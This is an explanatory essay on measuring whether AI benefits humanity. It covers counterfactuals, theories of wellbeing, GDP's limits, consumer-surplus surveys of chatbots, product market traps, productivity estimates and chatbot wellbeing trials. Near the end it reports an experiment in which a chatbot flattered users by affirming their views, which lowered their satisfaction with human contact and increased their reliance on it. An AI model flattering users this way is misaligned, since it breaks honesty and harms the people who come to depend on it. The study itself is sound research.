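# Measuring whether AI benefits humanity: quantitative metrics and qualitative judgement

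## What it means to say that AI benefits humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once needed a human mind, such as writing, translating, reading medical scans and teaching. Economists, philosophers, governments and AI companies try to judge AI's net benefit, which is the good it does people minus the harm, compared with what would have happened without it. Some rely on statistics and experiments, others on interviews, case studies and public deliberation, and most on a mixture.

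Some of those asking whether AI benefits humanity have a stake in the answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* assigns that mission to both its nonprofit foundation and the business the foundation controls. Fortune (2026) traced how OpenAI had reworded the mission over the years and quoted a critic, Ebrahim, who objected that the public will struggle to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The mission uses the word "benefits" but includes no test for whether the company has delivered any.

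Legislators also use the word "benefit" loosely. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, describes senators and witnesses repeatedly citing AI's tremendous potential benefits in health, education and the environment, and treating these as more important than any present harm. Among researchers, *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for technical work on how AI can improve lives as well as on how to prevent it from doing damage, and notes that more than a billion people now use standalone AI systems each month. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient and written by people from AI research, criticizes talk of putting AI in the service of humanity as "unarguable but content-free".

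### The five parts of the claim

"AI is net beneficial" is incomplete in the way that "Leeds is closer" is incomplete. Nobody can check it until the speaker has settled five things:

- Which AI: one product, all chatbots, or the whole technology?
- Compared with what?
- For whom?
- Over what period?
- In terms of which good?

The measured benefit of an AI system depends on what it is compared with, as a recent tutoring experiment shows. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 2,383 students who sat a mock section of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Each student then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or, in the control group, watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE, before taking a second test of the same length. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the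 control group, which is one and a half to two extra right answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, a gap small enough for the researchers to call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent.

The thing on the other side of the comparison is the counterfactual: the situation that would have obtained without the technology, or with a different version of it. Philosophers often define harm in the same way. On the account that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. If we assume for the moment that people's gains and losses can be added up, the whole idea fits on one line:

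net benefit = the sum, over everyone affected, of (wellbeing with the AI − wellbeing in the counterfactual)

Suppose an AI tutor raised scores by six points and a good human tutor raised them by ten. A school with no tutors would gain six points a pupil by buying the software, but a school that replaced its human tutors with it would lose four. The right counterfactual depends on the decision each school faces. A third comparison is with ordinary revision, which is what most pupils do anyway. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of that kind in GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils with access to an AI tutoring platform scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But almost a third of the pupils dropped out before the final test, and more of them left the control group than the AI group,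 which may have skewed the result.

Even careful researchers can overlook the counterfactual. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that one percentage point of improvement costs $4.81 with a human tutor and about half a cent with the cheapest AI tutor, a 918-fold difference. They priced human tutors at $75 an hour, so $4.81 a point implies a gain of about 15.6 points. But students with human tutors improved by only about 6.7 points more than the control group. The rest looks like improvement that students would have made without a tutor, perhaps because everyone spent five minutes going over their mistakes. If we count only the extra points, a human tutor costs about $11 a point. The AI tutor is still far cheaper, but the 918-fold difference does not measure the relative cost of the improvement each tutor added.

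A claim that AI benefits humanity should also specify which AI it covers. The six-point figure is an average over 13 AI tutors, whose running costs ranged from 7 cents a session to more than $21. Students disputed about 11% of the answers that one of the smaller models supplied to mathematics practice problems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor supervised by human experts, who checked every message and could rewrite it before a pupil saw it. Among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, those with the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Because this result comes from a human and an AI working together, a school that bought the AI tutor without the human supervision could not rely on it.

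Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, argue that even "machine learning for medical applications" is far too broad to assess, and that an assessor would have to narrow it to something like one type of skin cancer with a well-understood prognosis. This advice is sound, but it doesn't answer the original question, because mission statements and Senate hearings are about AI as a whole. Adding up assessments of individual products would not fully answer it either, because the same language model can tutor a pupil and write her homework essay for her. A wider scope also makes the counterfactual harder to observe. Researchers can withhold an AI tutor from a few hundred students for an hour, but they have no control group of countries without AI.

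To say that AI benefits humanity can mean that its gains outweigh its losses in total, or that everyone gains. A technology that made a billion people slightly better off and ruined a million might meet the first standard but would fail the second. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks of each model whether society as a whole benefits or a small group pockets the cost savings. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the second standard, arguing that people should design, develop and distribute advanced technology so that it benefits everyone. They base this on human rights, beneficence, the accident of where one is born, the shared stock of knowledge on which inventors draw, and global economic justice. One can accept their argument about what ought to happen while believing that AI currently falls well short.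 The people measured in the tutoring study were mostly students aged 18 to 23, and the result does not include the tutors who charge $75 an hour and might lose that income.

A judgement about whether AI is beneficial can also reverse over time. Students in *StudentBench* took the second test immediately after their hour of tutoring, so the scores can't be used to judge what they remembered a month later, or whether a year of such help would make them better or worse at working alone. For the economy as a whole, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects large gains in efficiency in the long run, but problems with jobs and incomes before then. The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which people now regard as broadly beneficial, although many who lived through it endured hardship for benefits that went to others.

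### What makes a life go better

Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for a person in its own right. A GRE score, by contrast, is an instrumental good, which matters for what it leads to, such as a place at graduate school. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, and each family gives a reason to prefer some indicators over others. An indicator is a single measured quantity taken as a sign of how well something is going.

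Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so the natural way to measure it is to ask people how they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses the best-known objection, Robert Nozick's experience machine. This imaginary device would give its users any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hedonists reply that such intuitions may be unreliable.

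Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view the novelist in the machine is badly off, because she wanted to write a book and has not written one. The theory owes much of its influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people. They turned to preferences because choices reveal them and money can measure their strength. The theory's indicators are therefore what people choose and what they will pay. But people want things that are bad for them. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. The addict satisfies many desires but seems no better off. Defenders answer by counting only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, but her purchases don't directly reveal those desires.

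Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. This view favours measuring health, education or social ties directly. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. Some theorists partly accept this objection and count a listed good only when the person enjoys or wants it.

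The choice of theory hardly matters for the tutor, since a student who learns more will probably be pleased, will have got what she wanted and will know more. It matters a good deal for an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. A lonely man who spends every evening with one may report good moods and pay his subscription gladly while seeing fewer people each month. A mood survey and sales figures would then suggest that the companion benefits him, while a count of his friends would suggest that it harms him.

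The Gradient essay accepts that nobody has settled which theory is right and proposes to focus on close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotion, which most of the theories support. Jenkins and Nericcio take a similar approach with a broad list of human capabilities, meaning the things people are able to do and to be. This is reasonable where the theories agree, but it will not settle the case of the companion, where someone has to decide what counts for more.

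### Metrics and judgement

A quantitative metric is a rule for turning observations into a number, so that two people who apply it to the same data get the same result. The number is often a proxy, an easier-to-obtain substitute for a measure of the thing one cares about. Time spent on a website is a proxy for how much its users value it, and a poor one if the site is habit-forming. Qualitative assessment is reasoned judgement based on interviews, observation, cases and deliberation, without a formula that determines the conclusion.

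Quantitative metrics and qualitative judgement overlap, because choosing a metric takes judgement. Jenkins and Nericcio give the example of a hospital official who must buy one of two AI systems for detecting diabetic eye disease. One raises more false alarms and the other misses more cases. Even with accurate error rates, the official still has to judge how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed diagnosis.

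The finding that AI and human tutors are equivalent also depends on judgement. Northcutt and colleagues had to decide how large a gap to tolerate, and chose a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' gains varied), or 4.09 points. That is two-thirds of the benefit of having an AI tutor. They had precedents for this threshold, and the combined result holds under a somewhat stricter one. But their data are consistent with AI tutors being about two points worse than human ones, and they could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. Judging whether two points matter requires knowing what the scores are used for.

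Qualitative judgements can also be turned into numbers. In the same project, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans, and the researchers turned 2,028 of these judgements into a ranking. They also scored lesson transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain, and acknowledged that this method favours longer conversations and wordier tutors. Counting how many people mention loneliness in a hundred interviews similarly turns a reader's interpretations into a number. Such numbers are only as good as the judgements behind them, even when they are as precise as Plato's calculation, recalled by Jenkins and Nericcio, that a just person's life is 729 times happier than an unjust person's.

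### GDP and Kuznets's warning

The most influential metric is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Its predecessor dates from the Great Depression. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) recounts that Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending but lacked the figures to plan it, so in 1932 the Senate directed officials to estimate the nation's income. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study, and his summary, *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), showed that the income paid out to individuals had fallen by 40% in three years.

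Kuznets warned in the full report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from a measure of national income. His total covered little beyond what people sold on the market, so it left out the housework of 30 million families, and a household that began to bake its bread instead of buying it would lower national income while eating just as well. Market prices also depend on who has money, so personal services fetch more in a country with a rich upper class than the same services do in a more equal one. Nor does the total show how income is distributed, or how hard and unpleasant the work of earning it was. Kuznets still thought that income per head, adjusted for changes in the value of money, shed light on how economic welfare was moving, but he objected to inferring a 30% fall in welfare from a 30% fall in income.

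GDP has the same limits. Kroese (2024), in *GDP in the Future*, points out that $100 spent on concert tickets adds as much to GDP as $100 spent on a lawsuit, and that GDP leaves out the natural resources a country uses up. The people who compile GDP routinely advise against treating it as a direct measure of wellbeing. The United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international accounting rules, repeats that advice. In May 2026, a UN expert group proposed a set of indicators to use alongside GDP.

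Output can overstate or understate AI's effect on welfare. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anything later run in it improves anyone's life. An hour with a human tutor adds $75 to GDP. If a student instead learns as much from software that costs seven cents to run, and pays little or nothing for it, measured output may fall even though she has lost nothing. GDP also excludes the value she gets beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus.

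## Valuing AI in money: output and consumer surplus

Sales records don't show consumer surplus, so economists estimate it by offering people money to go without a product. The smallest payment a person would take is her willingness to accept (WTA). Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her should agree to give it up for $30 a month, because she also saves the $20 subscription. Her WTA is already net of the price, so it equals her consumer surplus.

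Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored putting such offers to very large numbers of people online to value digital goods that cost users little or nothing. All three later worked on GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a supplement to GDP that counts what people gain from new and free goods as well as what they spend. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that counting Facebook alone adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2004 to 2017, and that better smartphones add 0.63 points.

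### What users want in exchange for a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who used these tools, and kept 1,908 of the responses. They asked each person whether she would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

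One answer reveals little about one person, since a woman who refuses $50 might want $51 or $5,000. But the seven groups differ only by chance, so the share of people who refuse at each price shows how valuations vary among users as a whole. The researchers drew a logit curve through the answers, which is the standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no data. It can be written as:

share of users who accept $p = 1 / (1 + (m / p)^β)

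Here m is the median WTA, the offer that half of users would accept, and β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median was $11.48.

The researchers calculated the mean as the area under a curve showing the share of users who refused each offer. Suppose three users would want at least $2, $10 and $300 respectively. All three refuse offers below $2, two refuse offers between $2 and $10, and one refuses offers from $10 up to $300. The area is 2 × 1 + 8 × 2/3 + 290 × 1/3 = 104, which is also the average of 2, 10 and 300. In the real survey, the researchers measured the area only up to $500, their highest offer, and found a mean of $124.50 a month.

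They then multiplied. About 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, or 115.33 million people, so:

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

That is a little under 0.6% of the US economy, which Axios (2026) puts at $30 trillion, though almost none of it appears in GDP. It is also about twelve times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025, according to one forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users keep most of the gain and the companies capture little of it.

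Putting the median in place of the mean gives a very different total:

$11.48 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $16 billion a year

The $172 billion is roughly what it would cost to pay every user the minimum they would accept to go without AI for a year, with payments capped at $500 a month each. The $16 billion is what the total would be if every user valued AI as much as the median user does. Users value AI differently, so the $16 billion isn't an alternative estimate of total surplus. The median is a better guide to what AI is worth to an ordinary user, and offering every user $12 a month would persuade about half of them to stop using it.

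The two totals differ so much because a minority of users value AI very highly. The published mean and median together imply that β is about 0.41. On that curve, about 27% of users would give up every AI tool for a month for $1, while the 29% who would refuse $100 account for more than 90% of the $172 billion. Regular use was the best predictor of a high valuation, and people who used AI at work also valued it more. Income made little difference among people who used the tools in similar ways.

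Valuations rose quickly over the previous year. In July 2025 the mean was $98 and the median $3.39, and with fewer users the total surplus was $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase by March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher valuations among the original number of users, $19 billion from new users at the old valuation, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page where Nguyen updates the estimate, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from additional users.

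The trend before 2025 is less clear. Collis gives an earlier total of $97 billion for 2024, using an average of $98, the same average the later paper reports for July 2025. But in the researchers' December 2024 survey of 502 people, the median was only 52 cents.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the $500 cap as conservative, because 12% of respondents refused even that sum and some would presumably have held out for much more. But when β is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the mean depends on the cap the researchers choose. With the same curve and a cap of $200, the mean would be about $65 and the total about $89 billion. With a cap of $1,000, they would be about $200 and $280 billion. The curve also implies that 18% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did, so it may be too high at the upper end,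 where most of the value lies. The estimated growth between surveys is more reliable than the estimated level, since the cap was the same each time.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer carelessly when nothing depends on their answers. Researchers can attach real stakes to such questions, as they did in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then picked one model at random and sold access at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. Participants could not change the price with their bids, so they did best by stating what the subscription was worth to them.

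Hypothetical answers could understate a product's value as well as inflate it. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when people stood to lose access as when the question was hypothetical. One product isn't enough evidence to justify scaling up the AI figure.

A bigger issue is the choice between WTA and willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give to obtain something. WTA is usually higher, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can refuse. A student with $50 to spare can't pay $200 for a chatbot, but she can turn down $200 to give it up. People also tend to ask more for things they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use WTA because their respondents already had access, which is the right choice for valuing the loss of AI to its present users. Someone deciding whether to bring AI to people who have never used it would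 have more reason to ask about WTP, and would probably get a lower number. Both measures count a dollar the same whether a person is rich or poor.

Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve is another simplification. People can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year, so the researchers think a year without AI might cost them more than twelve times as much as a month without it. Adding the surplus to GDP could also count some gains twice. Almost half the respondents used AI for work, and if some of them refused the money because AI helps them earn more, part of their gain is already in national income.

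Respondents also have to know how much AI helps them. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of the evidence up to March 2026, describes a 2025 experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools were limited, and programmers today might well save time. But a survey of those programmers would have recorded a benefit when AI had slowed them down.

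Finally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out the profits of AI companies and any effects on other people or on society, such as addiction and changes in expertise or the pace of scientific discovery. Some of these effects could be large. Imas describes another experiment, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without it, and finished only about two minutes sooner. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that any problem with people's preferences also affects WTA, including when a product has manipulated those preferences. The lonely man with the AI companion might refuse $500 because he has become dependent on it.

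### A large surplus from an unwanted product

A person who agrees to give up AI for a month assumes that everyone else will keep it. That assumption is right for her own decision but can be wrong for judging whether the product benefits people, because other people's use may change how much she loses by abstaining.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The researchers first asked how much each student would want for deactivating her own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much she would want if the other participating students at her university had also been asked to deactivate. Lastly, they asked whether she would prefer the whole group to deactivate together, and how much money she would take or forgo to get her way. The answers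 differed sharply, as these averages for current users show.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Others have also had an offer to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok gives its average user a surplus of $55. Yet the same users would on average pay $24 to be rid of it, provided that their fellow students went too. The researchers reconcile the two results by dropping an assumption that economists usually make, which is that a product has no effect on people who don't use it:

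surplus from not leaving alone = value of the product's existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

The average TikTok user values the app's existence at −$24. Being left out while others use it must then be worth −$79, since −24 − (−79) = 55. The $55 mostly measures how unpleasant it would be to be the only one missing. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people find it best to use a product they would prefer did not exist.

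Non-users were even worse off, as one would expect if the trap is real. On average they would have paid $65 to remove TikTok and $39 to remove Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. The same experiment with navigation apps, where people have little reason to feel left out, found that users valued the apps' existence highly. This makes it less likely that the questions themselves produced the negative values, or that students simply dislike technology companies. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later account for policymakers, reports that the most common reason such TikTok and Instagram users gave for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

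The experiment has weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who declined probably liked the apps more. The researchers planned to go ahead with the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They never did, although participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance at about 45%. Opinion was also divided. The median Instagram user still placed a small positive value on the app's existence, and only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% were willing to pay for a joint exit. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the experiment shows that a product can have a large positive surplus and still leave many of its own users worse off.

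We do not know whether generative AI is such a product, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask how much users would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to lose access together. Some uses could fit the pattern. A student who would rather write her own essays may use a chatbot because her classmates' essays have improved and her teacher grades on a curve. A job applicant may need AI to produce fifty applications because every other applicant now sends fifty. Both would turn down a lot of money to give up AI while others kept it. In other uses, such as working out what a rash might be or translating a letter, other people's use hardly matters, and the ordinary estimate of consumer surplus should be about right.

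The harm might also come from AI weakening the sources people used before. Ben-Porat, in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, models what happens when a chatbot draws users away from a forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. A forum is more useful the more people contribute to it, so each departure makes it worse for those who stay. Under some conditions in the model, all users would be better off without the chatbot, even though each of them chooses freely. The name comes from a traffic result in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey. The model proves that this outcome is possible, but not how common it is. A survey like the one by Bursztyn and colleagues, but about AI instead of TikTok, would test for it more directly.

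### What AI adds to output

AI may also benefit people who never use it, by making the economy more productive and so making goods cheaper or incomes higher. The best-known sceptical estimate is from Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024 and reflects what was known about AI then. Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks, and multiplies two quantities:

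productivity gain = share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

For the first quantity, he started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and another that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those. Together they give 4.6% of the economy. For the second, he took an average labour saving of 27% from early experiments with customer service agents and professional writers. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a 0.71% gain over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Collis compares this with estimates of half a percentage point a year from the economist Tyler Cowen and one and a half points from the bank Goldman Sachs.

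The arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is over the inputs. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu accepts that his estimate would be considerably higher if AI affected a larger share of tasks within the decade, or if it became able to discover new materials, drugs or services. He leaves out gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Cowen replied that the estimate, even if literally correct, is misleading if many of those gains arrive in years ten to fifteen.

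In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI makes research itself more efficient. If so, it would raise productivity growth for a long time, whereas a technology that only makes existing tasks cheaper gives a boost that fades once everyone has adopted it. Their view is a forecast based on the character of the technology, and they still describe AI's effect on labour productivity as uncertain.

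Acemoglu also considered harmful products, such as algorithms designed to manipulate people online. Using studies of the damage done by social media, he calculated that new products of this kind might raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. Each extra dollar of output would then come with a welfare loss of about 36 cents.

*contra acemoglu on ai*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI will do the same kind of harm as social media, and that he does not also account for good new products. Both objections are fair, and Acemoglu left the effects of new tasks out of his final productivity figure. His calculation illustrates how output and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is a poor guide to how far AI will make them diverge, because the 2% and the rate of harm are both assumptions.

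By late 2026 there were more data to compare with the forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annualized growth of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, with only 0.3% in manufacturing. The 2.1% and 3.6% rates differ enough to show that a single quarter's growth can be misleading.

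Some economists think AI has already raised productivity. Imas reports that Jason Furman, a former White House economist, found that productivity in early 2026 was 2.2% above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, and came to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson that AI was part of the reason. If AI explained a third of that difference, it would already have raised productivity by about as much as Acemoglu expected in ten years, although his estimate was for total factor productivity and Furman's figure is for output per hour.

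But the forecast is a weak counterfactual. It predates the pandemic, the spread of working from home and everything else that has changed since, so the difference between forecast and outcome cannot be attributed to AI without further evidence. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, which means the growth began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Growth has also not clearly sped up as AI has spread. Furman had found growth of 2.8% over the most recent year then available, but the latest figure is 2.1%.

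The pattern over time may not settle the matter either. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that a technology with many uses usually improves and gets cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and national productivity rises only later. Measured productivity may even fall at first, because employees spend time on training and reorganization that produce nothing to sell yet. In an article in The Decoder, Brynjolfsson argues that the United States is now leaving this phase and entering a "harvest phase", but he acknowledges that the data are noisy and that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

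Evidence from individual workplaces makes it plausible that AI adds something to output. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* finds large gains in controlled studies of particular tasks and firms. In one study that Imas describes, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues an hour. Such gains are smaller in the national figures. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review her work, so her output does not double. People in experiments also often receive training and instructions to use AI that many employees do not get.

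Some of the benefit may never become output. In a Danish study of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI, which Imas also summarizes, researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Yet 19% of workers whose employers provided both chatbots and training said they saved more than an hour a day. If they used that time to work more carefully or at an easier pace, they may well have benefited in ways that wouldn't show up in their pay or their firm's sales.

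The most direct attempt to isolate AI's contribution is a survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs, again described by Imas. Their answers implied that AI had raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. They expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. A single year of such gains would come close to Acemoglu's total for a decade. However, the gains came mainly from developing new products and reaching customers more effectively. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue rises at the rival's expense, so adding up the winners' gains would overstate the economy's overall gain.

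## Measuring effects on people's lives

Researchers can look for AI's effects on people's lives by asking people how their lives are going and comparing those who use AI with similar people who don't. This is more direct than looking at a firm's revenue or how much someone would have to be paid to give up a chatbot, since neither shows whether AI has made users' lives better.

### Life satisfaction and the wellbeing-year

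Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked a large sample of people "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Other questions ask how worthwhile their activities feel, and how happy and how anxious they were the day before. Many analysts prefer the life satisfaction question to the ones about yesterday, because the answer reflects both how people feel and how they judge their lives against what they hoped for.

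HM Treasury, in *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), explains how British officials can use the answers to compare policies. The unit is the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year:

wellbeing-years = change in life satisfaction × number of people × number of years

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for anxiety for six months, and each is 0.2 points more satisfied during that time than they would have been without it. The gain is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 100 wellbeing-years. Suppose also that 20 other users come to depend on the chatbot, and each loses two points for two years. They lose 2 × 20 × 2 = 80 wellbeing-years, which leaves a net benefit of 20. A survey of all 1,020 users at six months would find an average gain of about 0.16 points, but three-quarters of the loss would still be to come.

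Officials can convert the total into money. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* values a wellbeing-year at £13,000, the middle of a range. The lower end matches the value officials already put on a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. At £13,000 each, the 20 wellbeing-years are worth £260,000.

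As HM Treasury spells out, the sum assumes that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Nobody can check the second assumption directly, because two people who feel equally good about their lives may choose different numbers. People also get used to many changes, so an analyst who assumes a gain will last for years may greatly overstate it.

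A more practical difficulty is that AI's effects on life satisfaction may be too small to detect. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, users valued AI at an average of $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year. A wellbeing-year is worth roughly $17,000 at recent exchange rates. If the two methods agreed, AI would be raising the average user's life satisfaction by about 0.09 points. People's answers typically have a standard deviation of around two points, so a simple experiment would need about 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a gain. The chatbot trials described below are far smaller, so even if they find no effect on life satisfaction, the consumer surplus could still be as large as the survey suggests.

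One overall score can also hide opposite changes in different parts of a life. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, holds that people flourish to the extent that every part of their lives is good, and he counts their surroundings as well. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, list the six domains in which VanderWeele measures it:

- happiness and life satisfaction
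- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character
- social relationships
- financial security

VanderWeele treats the first five as good in themselves and financial security as a means of sustaining them. The lonely man with the AI companion might give the same answer as before about his life as a whole, even though six separate scores would show a rise in happiness and a decline in social relationships.

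### Trials of chatbot use

Heavy users of chatbots may be lonelier than other people because of the chatbots, or they may use chatbots because they are lonely. Following the same users over time doesn't settle the matter, since their lives also change for other reasons. HM Treasury therefore places most confidence in well-designed randomized trials. If chance decides who uses the AI, the groups should be alike at the start, and researchers can estimate its effect by subtraction:

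effect of AI = average change in the AI group − average change in the comparison group

A trial in student health shows why the second term matters. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed 486 undergraduates over a semester. Students who received an AI-based wellbeing programme became less lonely, but so did the control group, as one would expect when students are making friends. Loneliness fell significantly faster with the programme, so it seems to have helped. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the AI with the whole improvement.

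For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. But the study had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

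Their design is better suited to comparing kinds of chatbot, which differed little in their effects. For a given amount of daily use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely than people who typed, and those given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything. More strikingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month was going badly might both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

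In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that flattered them by affirming their views, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

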